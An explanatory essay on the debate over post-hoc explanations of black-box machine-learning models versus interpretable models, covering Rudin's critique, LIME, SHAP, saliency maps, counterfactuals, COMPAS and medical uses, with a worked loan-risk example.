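# Defenses of post-hoc explanation against calls to abandon black-box models

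## Black boxes, post-hoc explanations and interpretable models

A post-hoc explanation is an account of a machine-learning model's behavior that a separate procedure produces after training. Hospitals, lenders and courts use models whose workings people cannot follow, and researchers have built many tools for explaining such models from the outside. The best-known critic of these tools is Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), she argued that people who make high-stakes decisions should use models they can read, and that explaining an unreadable one afterwards is no substitute. Other researchers defend post-hoc explanation, and the debate depends on a few technical terms, some of which have more than one meaning.

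Rudin applies the term "black box" both to a function too complicated for any person to comprehend and to a function that its owner keeps secret. Deep neural networks are usually black boxes because of their complexity. They multiply their input by layers of learned numbers, called weights, and a single prediction can take millions of multiplications. Even small networks are hard to follow. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) trained one to predict law students' first-year grades from only three inputs, and it had hundreds of weights. COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again, is a black box because of secrecy. Rudin concludes from its documentation that people could read the model if the company released it. Releasing a deep network would do little to help people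 understand it.

### Interpretable models

An interpretable model, or glass-box model, is constrained in form so that people can see how it reaches its predictions. Rudin doubts that one definition can serve every field and describes a spectrum, from models that show how all the variables act together to models under a light constraint, such as a requirement that the output rise whenever a certain input rises. In *Methods Overview*, a chapter of his handbook *Interpretable Machine Learning* (third edition, 2025), Christoph Molnar also distinguishes models by whether a person can understand the whole model, some of its parts, or only how it reaches a single prediction. He would reserve "entirely interpretable" for very sparse regressions and very short decision trees, if for anything.

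A linear model multiplies each feature (an input such as age or income) by a weight and adds up the results. It is sparse if most weights are zero, so only a few features affect the result. Rudin defends sparsity with a psychological estimate that people can handle seven items at once, give or take two. Doctors and criminologists have long used a version called a scoring system, in which the weights are small whole numbers. One that Rudin reproduces predicts arrest within three years of release from prison. It adds one point for each of four facts, among them two or more prior arrests and release between the ages of 18 and 24, and subtracts one for release at 40 or later. A total of −1 corresponds to a risk of 11.9 percent, and 4 to 95.3 percent.

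Decision trees and rule lists use logical conditions instead of sums. In a standard decision tree, each internal node compares one feature with a threshold. The input goes left if its value is at or below the threshold and right if it is above, until it reaches a leaf, which holds the prediction. The tests along the path are the reason for the prediction. A rule list is a series of if-then statements, and the first one that applies determines the prediction. Rudin's example, again about arrests, checks three conditions in order and predicts arrest within two years if any of them is met: the person is male and aged 18 to 20, is aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offenses, or has more than three prior offenses. Otherwise, it predicts no arrest.

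A program called CORELS learned that list from data. It minimizes the sum of two terms, the share of training cases that the list misclassifies and a penalty, λ, for each rule. With λ at 0.01, it adds a rule only if doing so cuts the error by at least one percentage point.

Generalized additive models (GAMs), which the statisticians Trevor Hastie and Robert Tibshirani introduced in the 1980s, keep the sum of a linear model but replace its straight lines with curves:

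f(x) = f1(x1) + f2(x2) + ... + fd(xd)

Each function depends on a single feature, so one can plot it and see, for instance, how predicted risk changes between the ages of 20 and 50. Nori, Jenkins and colleagues (2019), in *InterpretML*, describe each curve as a lookup table. To reproduce a prediction by hand, one looks up the values for the person's age, income and so on, and adds them. For yes-or-no questions, a fixed function then turns the total into a probability.

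A GAM of this form cannot represent two features that matter more in combination than separately. The version with pairwise terms can:

f(x) = f1(x1) + ... + fd(xd) + the sum of fij(xi, xj) over selected pairs

*Missing Values and Imputation in Healthcare Data* (2023) holds that adding pairwise terms to a GAM does not make it less interpretable, because software can draw each term as a heatmap. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, is less sure, judging the surfaces that common programs learn too irregular for a practitioner to check against knowledge of the field, and proposes restricting each one to a simple bell shape. Researchers are still actively developing GAMs with pairwise terms. Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026) report in *Rethinking GA2Ms* that theirs ranks in the top third of methods on TALENT, a large benchmark of prediction from tabular data. Some deep networks also count as interpretable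 because their designers built an explanation into the architecture.

### A loan-risk model

The differences among explanation methods are easier to see on a model small enough to check by hand. Suppose that a lender scores applicants for risk with the formula

score = 2·x1 + 3·x2 + 4·x1·x2

Here x1 is 1 if the applicant has a late payment on record, x2 is 1 if the applicant has high debt, and each is 0 otherwise. Half the applicants have a late payment, half have high debt, and the two are independent, so each of the four combinations covers a quarter of the applicants. An applicant with neither scores 0, one with only a late payment 2, one with only high debt 3, and one with both 9. The average score is 3.5.

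The last term is an interaction, which adds four points that neither feature adds on its own. The model has the form of a GAM with one pairwise term, and anybody can read it. It is a convenient stand-in for a black box because one can compare every explanation of it with the true computation.

### How the main post-hoc methods work

A post-hoc method does not change the model, so it cannot make the predictions worse, as Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2021) point out in *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP*. Many of these methods are model-agnostic, meaning they only need to feed inputs to the model and read its outputs. Others require access to its internals.

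Explanations can be local, covering one prediction, or global, covering the model's behavior as a whole. Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, note that local explanations have a practical drawback, because a data scientist who relies on them has to check each prediction separately. Global explanations have a drawback too. Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2019), in *Explaining Explanations in AI*, describe a three-way trade-off between how simple an approximation is, how many cases it covers and how accurately it describes them.

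**LIME.** The name stands for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, a method from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*. The program takes one input and makes many altered copies of it, for example by deleting words from a text or graying out patches of an image. It runs the black box on every copy, gives more weight to the copies closest to the original, and fits a sparse linear model to the results. The weights of that linear model are the explanation. Formally, LIME selects from a class of simple models the model g that minimizes

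L(f, g, πx) + Ω(g)

where f is the black box, πx measures closeness to the input x, L is the error of g as an imitation of f near x, and Ω is the complexity of g. For a text, the user might cap the explanation at a fixed number of words.

For the loan applicant with both marks, the altered copies score 3 without the late payment, 2 without the high debt and 0 without either. If the user gives nearly all the weight to the original and the copies with a single change, the fitted model is 6·x1 + 7·x2 − 4. It is exact for those cases but wrong for an applicant with neither mark, who would get −4 instead of 0. If the user weights all four cases equally, the fit becomes 4·x1 + 5·x2 − 1. The same black box gets two different explanations because the user changed what counts as nearby.

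LIME and SHAP are feature attribution methods, which give each feature a number for its share in a prediction. SHAP is a family of methods that use the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a total.

**Saliency maps** highlight the pixels of an image that most affect a network's output. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) took the derivative of the network's score for a class, such as "dog", with respect to every pixel. This requires only one backward pass through the network, the same routine that computes derivatives during training. The map shows the size of each derivative, so a slight change to a bright pixel would move the score a lot. As with LIME, the result is a linear approximation that holds near one input. In the loan-risk formula, with x1 and x2 treated as continuous, the derivatives are 2 + 4·x2 for late payment and 3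 + 4·x1 for debt. These are 6 and 7 for the applicant with both marks, and 2 and 3 for the applicant with neither.

**Counterfactual explanations.** A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have produced a different outcome. In the example of Wachter and colleagues, a person with an income of £30,000 learns that the bank would have granted the loan at £45,000. To find such a statement, a program holds the model f fixed and searches for a new input x′ that minimizes

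λ·(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

where y′ is the desired output and d is the distance from the original input x. The program raises λ until f(x′) is close enough to y′.

The choice of distance measure affects which counterfactuals the search finds. When Wachter and colleagues used a plain squared distance on the law-school network, the search produced values such as 0.3 for a race variable that can only be 0 or 1. They then restricted the variable to 0 or 1 and adopted a distance that favors changing few features. For the two Black students among their five worked examples, the nearest counterfactual with an average grade included a change of race to white, which showed that the network's predictions depended on race. However, a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged does not prove that race played no part.

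One decision can also have several counterfactuals. If the lender refuses everyone who scores above 5, the applicant with both marks could get the loan by clearing either one.

A global surrogate is a readable model trained to imitate a black box across all its inputs. *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, a mid-1990s paper by Craven and Shavlik, describes an early example called TREPAN. The program grows a decision tree using the network's answers as training labels. When it has too few examples to choose the tree's next test, it can generate new inputs and run the network on them. Craven and Shavlik measured fidelity, the share of test cases on which the tree and network agree, at 85.7 to 95.9 percent on four tasks. Fidelity differs from accuracy. On heart-disease data, the tree agreed with the network in 94.1 percent of cases, while the network was right in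 84.5 percent and the tree in 81.8 percent.

For the loan-risk score, the best linear surrogate over all applicants is 4·x1 + 5·x2 − 1, which LIME also gives when it weights all four cases equally. This surrogate splits the interaction between the two features and is off by exactly one point for every applicant.

### Faithfulness

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches what the model computes. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), Alon Jacovi and Yoav Goldberg distinguish it from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. Their example is a text generator trained on explanations written by people. Its explanations of a model's decision may well be convincing, but they don't necessarily describe how the model reached that decision. Jacovi and Goldberg think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when legal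 consequences depend on it.

Matching the model's outputs does not establish that a surrogate is faithful either. Suppose the lender's records contained only applicants with both marks or neither. A surrogate that multiplied x2 by 9 would then match every score on file while ignoring late payments, which the real formula uses.

Researchers cannot observe a black box's reasoning directly, so they test faithfulness indirectly. One common test, comprehensiveness, removes the features that an explanation ranks highest and measures how far the prediction falls. A large fall supports the explanation. Another test, sufficiency, keeps only those features, and a small fall supports the explanation. For an explanation that names high debt as the main reason for the score of 9, removing the debt lowers the score by 7, and keeping only the debt lowers it by 6. A third test checks whether the attributions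 add up to the difference between the prediction and a baseline. Some methods satisfy that condition by construction and, as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) observes, pass trivially.

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) documents cases in which two of these tests rank the same pair of explanations in opposite order, so an auditor's choice between two explanations may depend on which test the auditor uses. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes validating faithfulness as an open problem.

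## The case for abandoning black boxes

In August 2016 the US military's research agency, DARPA, announced a program called Explainable AI. It aimed to let users "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" AI systems (quoted in Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025, *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*). Two post-hoc explanation methods, LIME and SHAP, appeared in 2016 and 2017 and spread quickly. According to *Research integrity and data ethics in AI-driven integrated healthcare*, post-hoc methods now dominate in medicine, where researchers have applied LIME and SHAP to predictions of death and sepsis and to decisions about cancer. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO held a competition in which it told entrants to build a black box that predicts loan defaults and then explain it.

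Rudin wrote against this trend, first in a 2018 workshop paper and then in a longer 2019 journal version. She limits her argument to high-stakes decisions and troubleshooting models. She rejects the common assumption that a readable model must be less accurate, and points out that DARPA's chart of this trade-off was not based on data. Most of her case, however, is about problems with the explanations.

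### Explanations that are wrong somewhere

Rudin argues that any explanation people still need alongside a black box must differ from it on some inputs. If an explanation matched the black box on every input, it would compute the same thing in a form people could read, and a court or lender could use it instead of the black box.

An explanation that agrees with the model 90 percent of the time is wrong the other 10 percent, and users generally cannot tell which cases those are. The errors may also be concentrated in one group of people. For example, the best linear surrogate for the loan-risk score is 4·x1 + 5·x2 − 1. If the lender refuses everyone who scores above 2, the surrogate gives the right decision for three of the four combinations of marks. But it wrongly refuses every applicant who has only a late payment, because it gives them 3 and the real formula gives them 2.

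Rudin concludes that someone who cannot trust the explanations cannot trust the black box either. That holds only if the explanations were the reason for trusting the model. A hospital could instead rely on the model's test results, as some medical critics of explanation would prefer.

### Matching predictions with the wrong features

A surrogate can also reproduce a model's predictions using features that the model ignores. Most models that predict rearrest use age and criminal history but not race. Because age and criminal history correlate with race in the data Rudin has studied, a surrogate could match the predictions fairly well with the rule that a person "is predicted to be arrested because they are black". A judge who read this rule would be misinformed about how the model made its prediction. Rudin prefers to call such results summaries of predictions rather than explanations.

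She thinks the news organization ProPublica made this mistake in 2016, when it accused COMPAS of racial bias. She also thinks it may be the main flaw that the criminologists Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp identified in their rejoinder to ProPublica, *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses* (2016).

ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (2016) used logistic regression, a standard model for yes-or-no outcomes, to predict whether each of 6,172 defendants in Broward County, Florida, received a medium or high COMPAS score rather than a low one. The inputs were race, age bracket, sex, number of prior offenses, seriousness of the charge and whether the person reoffended within two years. With the other inputs held equal, black defendants were 45 percent more likely than white defendants to get a higher score.

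Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, repeated the regression and also found a large effect of race. They argue that it could come from a wrong assumption about age. Race correlates with age in these data, so a regression that models age incorrectly can attribute part of the effect of age to race. ProPublica had used three broad age brackets, which treat everyone under 25 as the same age. Rudin and her coauthors plotted the raw COMPAS scores against age and looked at the lowest score at each age, which should belong to people with no criminal history or other risk factors. The documentation describes a linear formula, so these scores should have fallen on a straight line. Instead they formed a curve that was steepest among the young.

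They then subtracted the age curve from every score and tried to predict the remainder, with and without race as an input. Including race hardly helped. For the general score, it reduced the error of their most accurate method by about 3 percent. Rudin and colleagues infer that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race once age and criminal history are taken into account. They present this as a hypothesis, since only the company could confirm it. They had none of the questionnaire items on work, education and drug use, and their models left much of the score unexplained.

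Another of ProPublica's findings does not depend on the regression. Among defendants who did not reoffend within two years, COMPAS had rated 45 percent of black defendants as medium or high risk, compared with 23 percent of white defendants. These figures come from counting the tool's errors, so they hold whatever formula produced the scores. Rudin and colleagues answer that a model based on age alone is just as unfair by this measure. If so, the gap is real but does not show that COMPAS uses race.

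### What explanations leave out

Even a correct explanation can leave out so much that it makes no sense. Rudin's main example is the saliency map, which she illustrates with a picture that a network wrongly labels as a cat. The map shows which parts of the picture affected the result, but not how they led to "cat". She adds that researchers tend to publish maps only for correctly labeled pictures, which gives readers too much confidence in both the map and the network.

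The same difficulty arises with medical scans. Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2022) defend explanation in *Why we do need Explainable AI for Healthcare*, but they concede that if a map highlights a kidney, a doctor cannot know whether the network recognized a kidney or responded to another pattern in the same pixels.

Counterfactual explanations leave out how hard a change would be for the person making it. Rudin imagines a loan applicant who could qualify by cutting debt by $5,000 and increasing savings by half, or by finding a job that pays $500 more a week. The applicant needs to hear about the easier option, but the bank rarely knows which one that is, and the applicant may discover only later that the better-paid job is harder to get than expected.

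Decision-makers also know things that are not in the database. COMPAS scores do not account for how serious the current crime is, so a judge has to allow for that separately. A readable scoring system would let the judge see that this factor was missing and decide how far to adjust the result, whereas a judge using a black box may not know it is missing and has no good way to work out how much it should count. Rudin regards this as a problem for every black box, with or without an explanation.

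### Errors in a complicated procedure

Adding an explanation gives an organization two models to troubleshoot instead of one. When a result looks wrong, the fault may lie in the black box, the explanation or the data entered.

Rudin uses COMPAS to show how easily the data can go wrong. Its questionnaire has more than 130 items. If staff make a mistake on 1 percent of the items, and the mistakes are independent, the share of forms with at least one mistake is

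1 − 0.99^130 ≈ 0.73

or about 73 percent. The CORELS rule list needs only three inputs, so at the same error rate about 3 percent of its forms would contain a mistake.

The figure for COMPAS is probably too high, because not every item affects the risk score. In 2018 the tool's owner, equivant, objected to researchers' count of 137 inputs, stating in its *Official Response to Science Advances* that most of them measure a defendant's needs and play no part in the prediction. The documentation that Rudin and colleagues examined links the general score to 26 questionnaire items and two ages. With 28 inputs, about 25 percent of forms would contain a mistake, still about eight times the rate for the rule list.

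Nobody outside the company can say how often such mistakes change a score. In the Broward County records, Rudin and colleagues found a defendant with 22 arrests and 40 charges, including robbery, who received the lowest possible score for risk of violence. They could not tell whether someone had entered the record incorrectly, the software had miscalculated, or the formula gives such a record little weight.

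Critics claim that people can find a mistake more easily in a short formula, and that a defendant can challenge a calculation only if it is open to inspection. *Transparency and Simplicity in Criminal Risk Assessment* (2020) cites the case of a Mr. Rodríguez, who was refused parole because of an error. Simple, public scoring systems also suffer from typing errors. In California, somebody entered a criminal history figure that was far too low into one such system, and the court released the defendant, who murdered a bystander before the trial.

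Rudin also thinks companies have too little reason to prevent such errors. A prisoner may serve extra years because of a mistake in a risk score, while the company that sold the score loses nothing. Her other example is BreezoMeter, which supplied Google with air-quality ratings during the 2018 California wildfires. Its model rated the air as ideal for outdoor activities when other models showed it was dangerous and people were finding ash on their cars. The model was secret, so outsiders could not find out why.

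### The medical critics

Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2021) apply the argument about faithfulness to medicine in *Beware Explanations from AI in Health Care*. Doctors who read an unfaithful explanation may wrongly believe that they understand the model better. Babic and colleagues call this "ersatz understanding".

They add that explanations can be unstable. Changing a few pixels of a scan can produce a very different explanation, which not even an expert can account for. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* (2026) also criticizes current methods for instability, limited fidelity and too little clinical testing.

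Explanations may not help much after an accident either. A medical AI system can have several black-box components, so an investigator would have to piece together partial and approximate explanations of them. Babic and colleagues also expect that users will fit a simple explanation into a story they already believe and become overconfident.

Rudin would replace the black box with an interpretable model, but Babic and colleagues would often keep it and drop the demand for an explanation. They want regulators to assess how a device performs when its users operate it and to require clinical trials for at least some of the riskier devices. When they wrote, the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared most AI devices as substantially equivalent to products already on the market, usually without a trial. Babic and colleagues compare medical AI to prescription drugs. Many doctors know little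 about the trials behind a drug, but they have good reason to prescribe it because regulators and other experts have examined it.

Ghassemi and colleagues, also writing about medicine in 2021, distinguished explanation from justification. As Hatherley and colleagues summarize it, an account of how a model reached its output does not show that a doctor should accept that output. This holds even if the account is perfectly faithful. Anyone can see that the loan-risk formula gives an applicant with both marks 2 + 3 + 4 = 9, but the sum does not show that such applicants fail to repay. The objection therefore applies to interpretable models too, and does not favor them over black boxes.

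Ghassemi and colleagues see some use for explanations of a model's general behavior. According to Cinà and colleagues, their doubts concern individual patients, because a doctor often can't judge whether an explanation makes sense and so falls back on intuition. Cinà and colleagues think this is mainly a problem with images. When a model uses health records, an explanation can point to a patient's glucose level, which a doctor can assess.

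### Where the critics still accept black boxes

None of these critics wants to ban black boxes everywhere. Babic and colleagues accept them for diagnosis and treatment when they are more accurate than interpretable models, and give the example of a neural network that detects more than 15 types of irregular heartbeat. They also think researchers can use approximate explanations to form hypotheses and then test them. But they object to black boxes for decisions about fairness. If a hospital has too few dialysis machines and uses predicted kidney damage to decide who gets one, they think patients should be able to know the rules in advance. For such decisions, they would use an interpretable model even if it were somewhat less accurate.

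Rudin allows black boxes in knowledge discovery, when analysts explore and refine data before choosing a final model. An analyst can train a black box to find out what accuracy is achievable, then look for an interpretable model that reaches it. She also concedes that an explanation can expose a faulty model. One network for reading chest X-rays had learned to use the word "portable", which was printed on some of the images and indicated the type of machine. Rudin writes that an interpretable model, or "even an explainable model", would have revealed this.

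Rudin had not come across a high-stakes task that requires a black box, but she leaves open the possibility that one exists. Her two policy proposals allow for that possibility. The stronger one would prohibit deploying a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performed equally well. The weaker one would only require organizations that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. She considers either proposal better than the kind of right to an explanation associated with European data protection law, because it is unclear whether the law requires the explanation to be accurate, complete or faithful to the model.

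## The reply that an approximate explanation can still inform

Several philosophers have answered Rudin's statement that "explanations must be wrong". They accept that an explanation simple enough to read will differ from a complex black box on some inputs, but argue that it can still be useful. Scientists have learned a great deal about gases and economies from models they know to be false, and people might learn about a neural network in the same way.

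### Understanding through false models

Traditional philosophy of science requires an explanation to be true, a condition called factivity. Páez (2020), in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, argues that explanations of a deep network can't meet this condition, because nobody can trace the network's successes and failures to particular causal paths through its hidden layers. He proposes that researchers aim instead for understanding, which can include some falsehood. A subway map misstates the distances between stations and the course of the tunnels, but passengers can use it because it has the right lines, stations and intersections. An engineer can use Newtonian physics to find out why a bridge collapsed, even though the theory is strictly false.

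Páez borrows the phrase "true enough" from the philosopher Catherine Elgin. A model is true enough if it is approximately true, or if it departs from the truth only in ways that don't matter for the purpose at hand. He adds the conditions that a surrogate should be as faithful to the black box as possible, that its limits should be fully disclosed, and that its users must know where it is reliable and where it fails.

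Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, restates the critics' case as an argument with three premises:

1. The explanation does not compute the same function as the black box.
2. The explanation is not perfectly faithful to the black box.
3. An explanation with both of these shortcomings probably does not give people a significant degree of understanding.

Fleisher grants the first two and rejects the third, because many scientific models have both shortcomings and people still learn from them. The ideal gas law, PV = nRT, treats gas molecules as if they did not interact. A well-known model of blood sharing among vampire bats departs further from reality. To explain how bats that have fed could evolve to share blood with bats that have not, biologists treat sharing as a repeated game between two players, in which each benefits from sharing because the other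 shares in return. The model assumes an infinite population that reproduces asexually, which leaves out the random effects that finite size and sexual reproduction add in real populations. Those effects would make the long-run benefit of sharing harder to see.

Philosophers call deliberate distortions of this kind idealizations, and Fleisher finds the same benefits in LIME. Its linear formula is simple enough to work out by hand. It grays out parts of a picture to mark them as irrelevant to the result, much as the gas law does with molecular interactions by setting them to zero. LIME also covers only small changes in the input, and a loan applicant usually finds it more useful to know the effect of a modest rise in income than the effect of a completely different credit history.

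He admits that these benefits are weak evidence, since anyone can make up a simple model that is plainly false. He also concedes that LIME and SHAP can rank different features as most important for the same decision, and that successful uses may be rare now. He claims only that no objection in principle rules such methods out.

*Scientific Theory of a Black-Box* (2026) takes a related position, applying the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's standard for scientific theories to explanations of models. On his view, a theory has to fit what people can observe and be useful, but need not be literally true about what they cannot observe. This standard is lenient, because a surrogate can fit every observed score without using a feature that the black box uses.

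### When an idealization succeeds

Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, agrees that an explanation is not faulty merely because it is false, but thinks Fleisher has shown only that methods such as LIME aim to be good idealizations. Some idealizations fail. In 2021 the Dutch health institute RIVM built a model of nitrogen pollution that, to save computation, treated nitrogen from roads as spreading only 5 kilometers but let nitrogen from farms spread much farther. The shortcut attributed too much of the pollution to farms, and the modelers later had to remove it.

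Physicists, by contrast, can check what the gas law leaves out. When they add terms for the interactions between molecules, the result hardly changes at low pressure and high temperature. At high pressure these terms matter, so physicists use a different equation. People who use the law also tend to know enough physics to recognize where it fails, while a patient or loan applicant seldom knows enough to recognize where an explanation fails.

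Sullivan suggests ways to test whether an explanation of a black box is equally successful. One is to require the surrogate and the black box to give the same output for every input. Another is to remove the features the explanation treats as irrelevant and see whether the black box makes the same decision. A looser version would require either result to hold only with high probability. She thinks that might be enough for debugging, but not for a person who wants the actual reason for a decision.

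LIME and SHAP do not pass the first test. In one comparison that Sullivan cites, even the best method agreed with the black box only about 85 percent of the time. She knows of no experiment that carries out the second test, although the sufficiency test, which keeps only the features an explanation ranks highest, comes close. She expects the methods to do badly, because researchers have built models for which LIME and SHAP fail to show the most important feature.

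The first test is too strict, however. As Rudin points out, a surrogate that passed it would make the black box unnecessary. The gas law would fail the test, yet physicists trust it because they know roughly how large its error is and when that error grows.

The loan-risk example shows how much difference this knowledge makes. The best linear surrogate, 4·x1 + 5·x2 − 1, is off by one point for every applicant. Suppose the lender refuses everyone who scores above 2, and gives applicants the surrogate along with a guarantee that it is never off by more than one point. An applicant with only a late payment gets 3 from the surrogate, which wrongly implies a refusal, but the guarantee shows that the true score could be anywhere from 2 to 4, so the applicant knows the decision could go either way. For the other three combinations of marks, the whole range falls on one side of the cutoff, so those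 applicants can work out the decision from the surrogate.

Without the guarantee, the same formula would mislead those applicants without warning. Rudin's objection that users cannot tell which explanations are wrong therefore applies to approximations whose error is unknown. Anyone can check four combinations of marks, but a network with thousands of inputs has too many combinations to check one by one. Computer scientists have also proved that strong guarantees are infeasible for many complex models.

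### What a doctor can do with an approximation

Hatherley and colleagues defend post-hoc explanations in medicine on more practical grounds. They first point out that the reasons human experts give often do not match how they reached their judgment. Hospitals rely on those reasons anyway, and Hatherley and colleagues see no cause to hold software to a higher standard.

They do acknowledge a problem with giving reasons that are not the real ones. Suppose a manager says a project was rejected for lack of money but is actually worried about losing influence. Lack of money may be a good justification, but finding the money would not change the manager's decision. Similarly, an applicant given an unfaithful explanation of a loan refusal could fix the stated problem and be no better off.

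Hatherley and colleagues claim that one benefit of explanations is functional understanding, the ability to predict how a system's output will change when its input changes. A doctor with this ability can better judge how much weight to give the output, even without knowing how the system computed it. They also cite an experiment in which radiologists made more accurate decisions when they saw saliency maps alongside the system's predictions.

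They cite Páez in support of the first point, but Páez thinks functional understanding is not enough. In his view, a user with nothing more must trust the black box "as one trusts a reliable oracle". The relation between inputs and outputs in past data may not hold in new data, and knowing it does not help establish who is responsible when an unexpected decision harms someone. He wants users to have at least a rough grasp of how the model works in cases like the one they face. His worry is reasonable for a hospital that replaces its scanners, since doctors who learned how the system responds to the old images may predict its responses to the new ones badly.

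Hatherley and colleagues also think explanations can help doctors justify their decisions. They accept that an explanation is not itself a justification, but think a doctor can combine it with what Theunissen and Browning (2022) call institutional explanations, such as what the designers did to avoid bias and how they worked with the doctors who would use the system. Information about the training data and the system's known weaknesses would further strengthen the justification. But much of this evidence would be available without a post-hoc explanation, so it is hard to say how much the explanation adds. Babic and colleagues, who would rely on clinical trials, could accept nearly all of this evidence.

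Hatherley and colleagues make a deliberately modest argument. They hold that opacity causes several problems, which call for different remedies rather than one "silver bullet". A doctor may be unable to justify accepting an output, to detect bias in it, or to resolve a disagreement with it. Developers could discourage doctors from deferring to the system, for example, by making them record their own judgment before they see its recommendation. Hospitals also need to train staff and keep monitoring a system once it is in use.

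This defense compares a black box that has an explanation with the same black box without one. Rudin mainly compares explained black boxes with interpretable models. An explanation could be better than none and still be worse than an interpretable model.

### Explanations as sources of hypotheses

Scientists often study a model to learn about the world, and an explanation can help them decide what to investigate. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) argues that an explanation need only be true within stated limits, which Oh calls "bounded factivity", provided that researchers then test what it suggests.

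Oh's example is a study of type 2 diabetes by Klein and colleagues (2024), who trained networks on images of human pancreas tissue and applied several explanation methods to them. Accounts of the disease usually focus on beta cells, which make insulin, but the most accurate network relied more on alpha cells, delta cells and nerve tissue. The explanations also led the researchers to look at fat cells near the islets, the clusters that contain all three cell types. They measured the distance from the islets to the fat cells and found that, after adjusting for age, sex and body mass index, it was significantly shorter in people with diabetes. Oh takes this to suggest that chemical signals from fat cells affect how the islets work.

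The distance is a property of the tissue, so the finding holds even if the explanation misdescribed the network. For the same reason, the finding is not evidence that the explanation was faithful. It also does not show that nearby fat cells harm the islets, which would take further experiments. Oh acknowledges that he relies mainly on one case and gives no way to measure how tight the limits on an explanation should be. His defense also offers little support for using such explanations in high-stakes decisions about individuals, because a judge cannot run a follow-up study before ruling on bail.

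Oh also replies to Rudin that people accept interpretable models even though these simplify the world and fit it imperfectly, so they can accept an explanation that fits a black box imperfectly. But an interpretable model can be wrong only about the world, whereas explaining a black box adds a second possible error, since the explanation can also be wrong about the model. And when a defendant asks how a court's model produced a score, the court can give the exact calculation if the model is interpretable.

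Oh later narrowed his position, arguing with Jin in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) that even a perfectly faithful explanation of a perfectly reliable model does not establish how the world works. A reliable model's predictions match real outcomes, but the model may reach them through a different process from the one that produces those outcomes in nature. A faithful explanation would then describe the model's process.

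Researchers studied networks that learned to detect COVID-19 from chest X-rays. Saliency maps showed that the networks relied partly on the markers that label the left or right side of the body. The researchers confirmed this by swapping markers between images, which changed the output far more than swapping random patches of the same size. The markers were informative only because the positive and negative images came from different sources, and the networks lost about half their performance at new hospitals. The maps were faithful, but they highlighted the markers in the same way as diseased lung, so recognizing that the markers were irrelevant to the disease required knowledge of X-rays.

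Testing at more hospitals will not always expose such a problem. If sick patients were positioned differently from healthy ones in every hospital the researchers could reach, a network that detects posture would make the same predictions as one that detects disease, and no accuracy test on those patients could tell them apart. Researchers would need a case such as a sick patient in a healthy patient's position, and they would have to know enough about the disease to look for one or create it.

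Oh and Jin conclude that explanations of reliable models can supply hypotheses about the world, but only with support from outside evidence. The argument applies to interpretable models too. A doctor could read a scoring system that adds two points for posture and know exactly what it computes, but would still need medical knowledge to see that posture is not a symptom.

### Explanations as statistics

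Rudin suggested a change of terminology that brings the two sides closer. She noted that many methods show how predictions vary with the features without reproducing the model's calculations. She proposed calling their results "summaries of predictions", "summary statistics" or "trends", because she thought the word "explanation" misleads people about what the model does.

Her proposal also limits the claim that explanations must be wrong. She defines an explanation as a second model meant to replicate most of the first model's behavior. A simple copy of a complicated function will be wrong somewhere, but a summary doesn't have to copy the function, so it can be accurate. For example, the average loan-risk score is 3.5, which is true of the applicants as a group even though none of them scores 3.5. It is also exactly true that an applicant with both marks would score 3 instead of 9 without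 the late payment.

*Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics* (Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg, 2024) develops the idea in detail. A statistic such as a mean reduces a large dataset to one number or a few. LIME, SHAP, saliency maps and counterfactual explanations summarize a function in the same way, often using a particular input and a distribution of data as well. Error rates and measures of fairness are also statistics of functions. Bordt and colleagues therefore think explanation methods resemble human explanations only superficially, whereas Hatherley and colleagues rely on that resemblance.

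Bordt and colleagues say that a statistic has an interpretation if it captures an ordinary question and is clearly connected to it. A counterfactual explanation has one because it answers what would have to change for the result to be different. Feature attribution methods are supposed to show which features are important, but they often give very different answers. Bordt and colleagues infer that the methods cannot all be measuring the same thing, and that the link between their numbers and the question of importance is too unclear for the numbers to have an interpretation.

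Some of this disagreement arises because "important" can mean several things. In the loan-risk formula, removing the late payment from an applicant with both marks lowers the score by 6 points, while adding one to an applicant with neither mark raises it by 2. The average effect across all applicants is 4 points. All three numbers are correct, but an applicant with both marks who is told only the average would underestimate how much clearing the late payment would lower their score. Such a number is informative if the user knows what it measures.

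Even a statistic with a clear interpretation is easy to misread. A p-value is the probability of getting data at least as extreme as those observed if the hypothesis being tested, usually that there is no effect, were true. Scientists often mistake it for the probability that the hypothesis is true. Bordt and colleagues expect more confusion with methods such as SHAP, which they think will mainly help experts. They warn against concluding that a model is fair because an explanation gives race a value of zero. They think auditors should measure fairness directly and use explanations, if at all, to find out why a model is unfair.

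They also see an advantage in interpretable models, since it is usually fairly clear which questions one can answer by reading them. A doctor can see from a GAM's curves whether the model rates patients with pneumonia as high-risk and how a prediction would change with a patient's age. The curves do not show whether the model would discriminate against a disadvantaged group once a hospital starts using it, so the hospital would need a separate measure of fairness.

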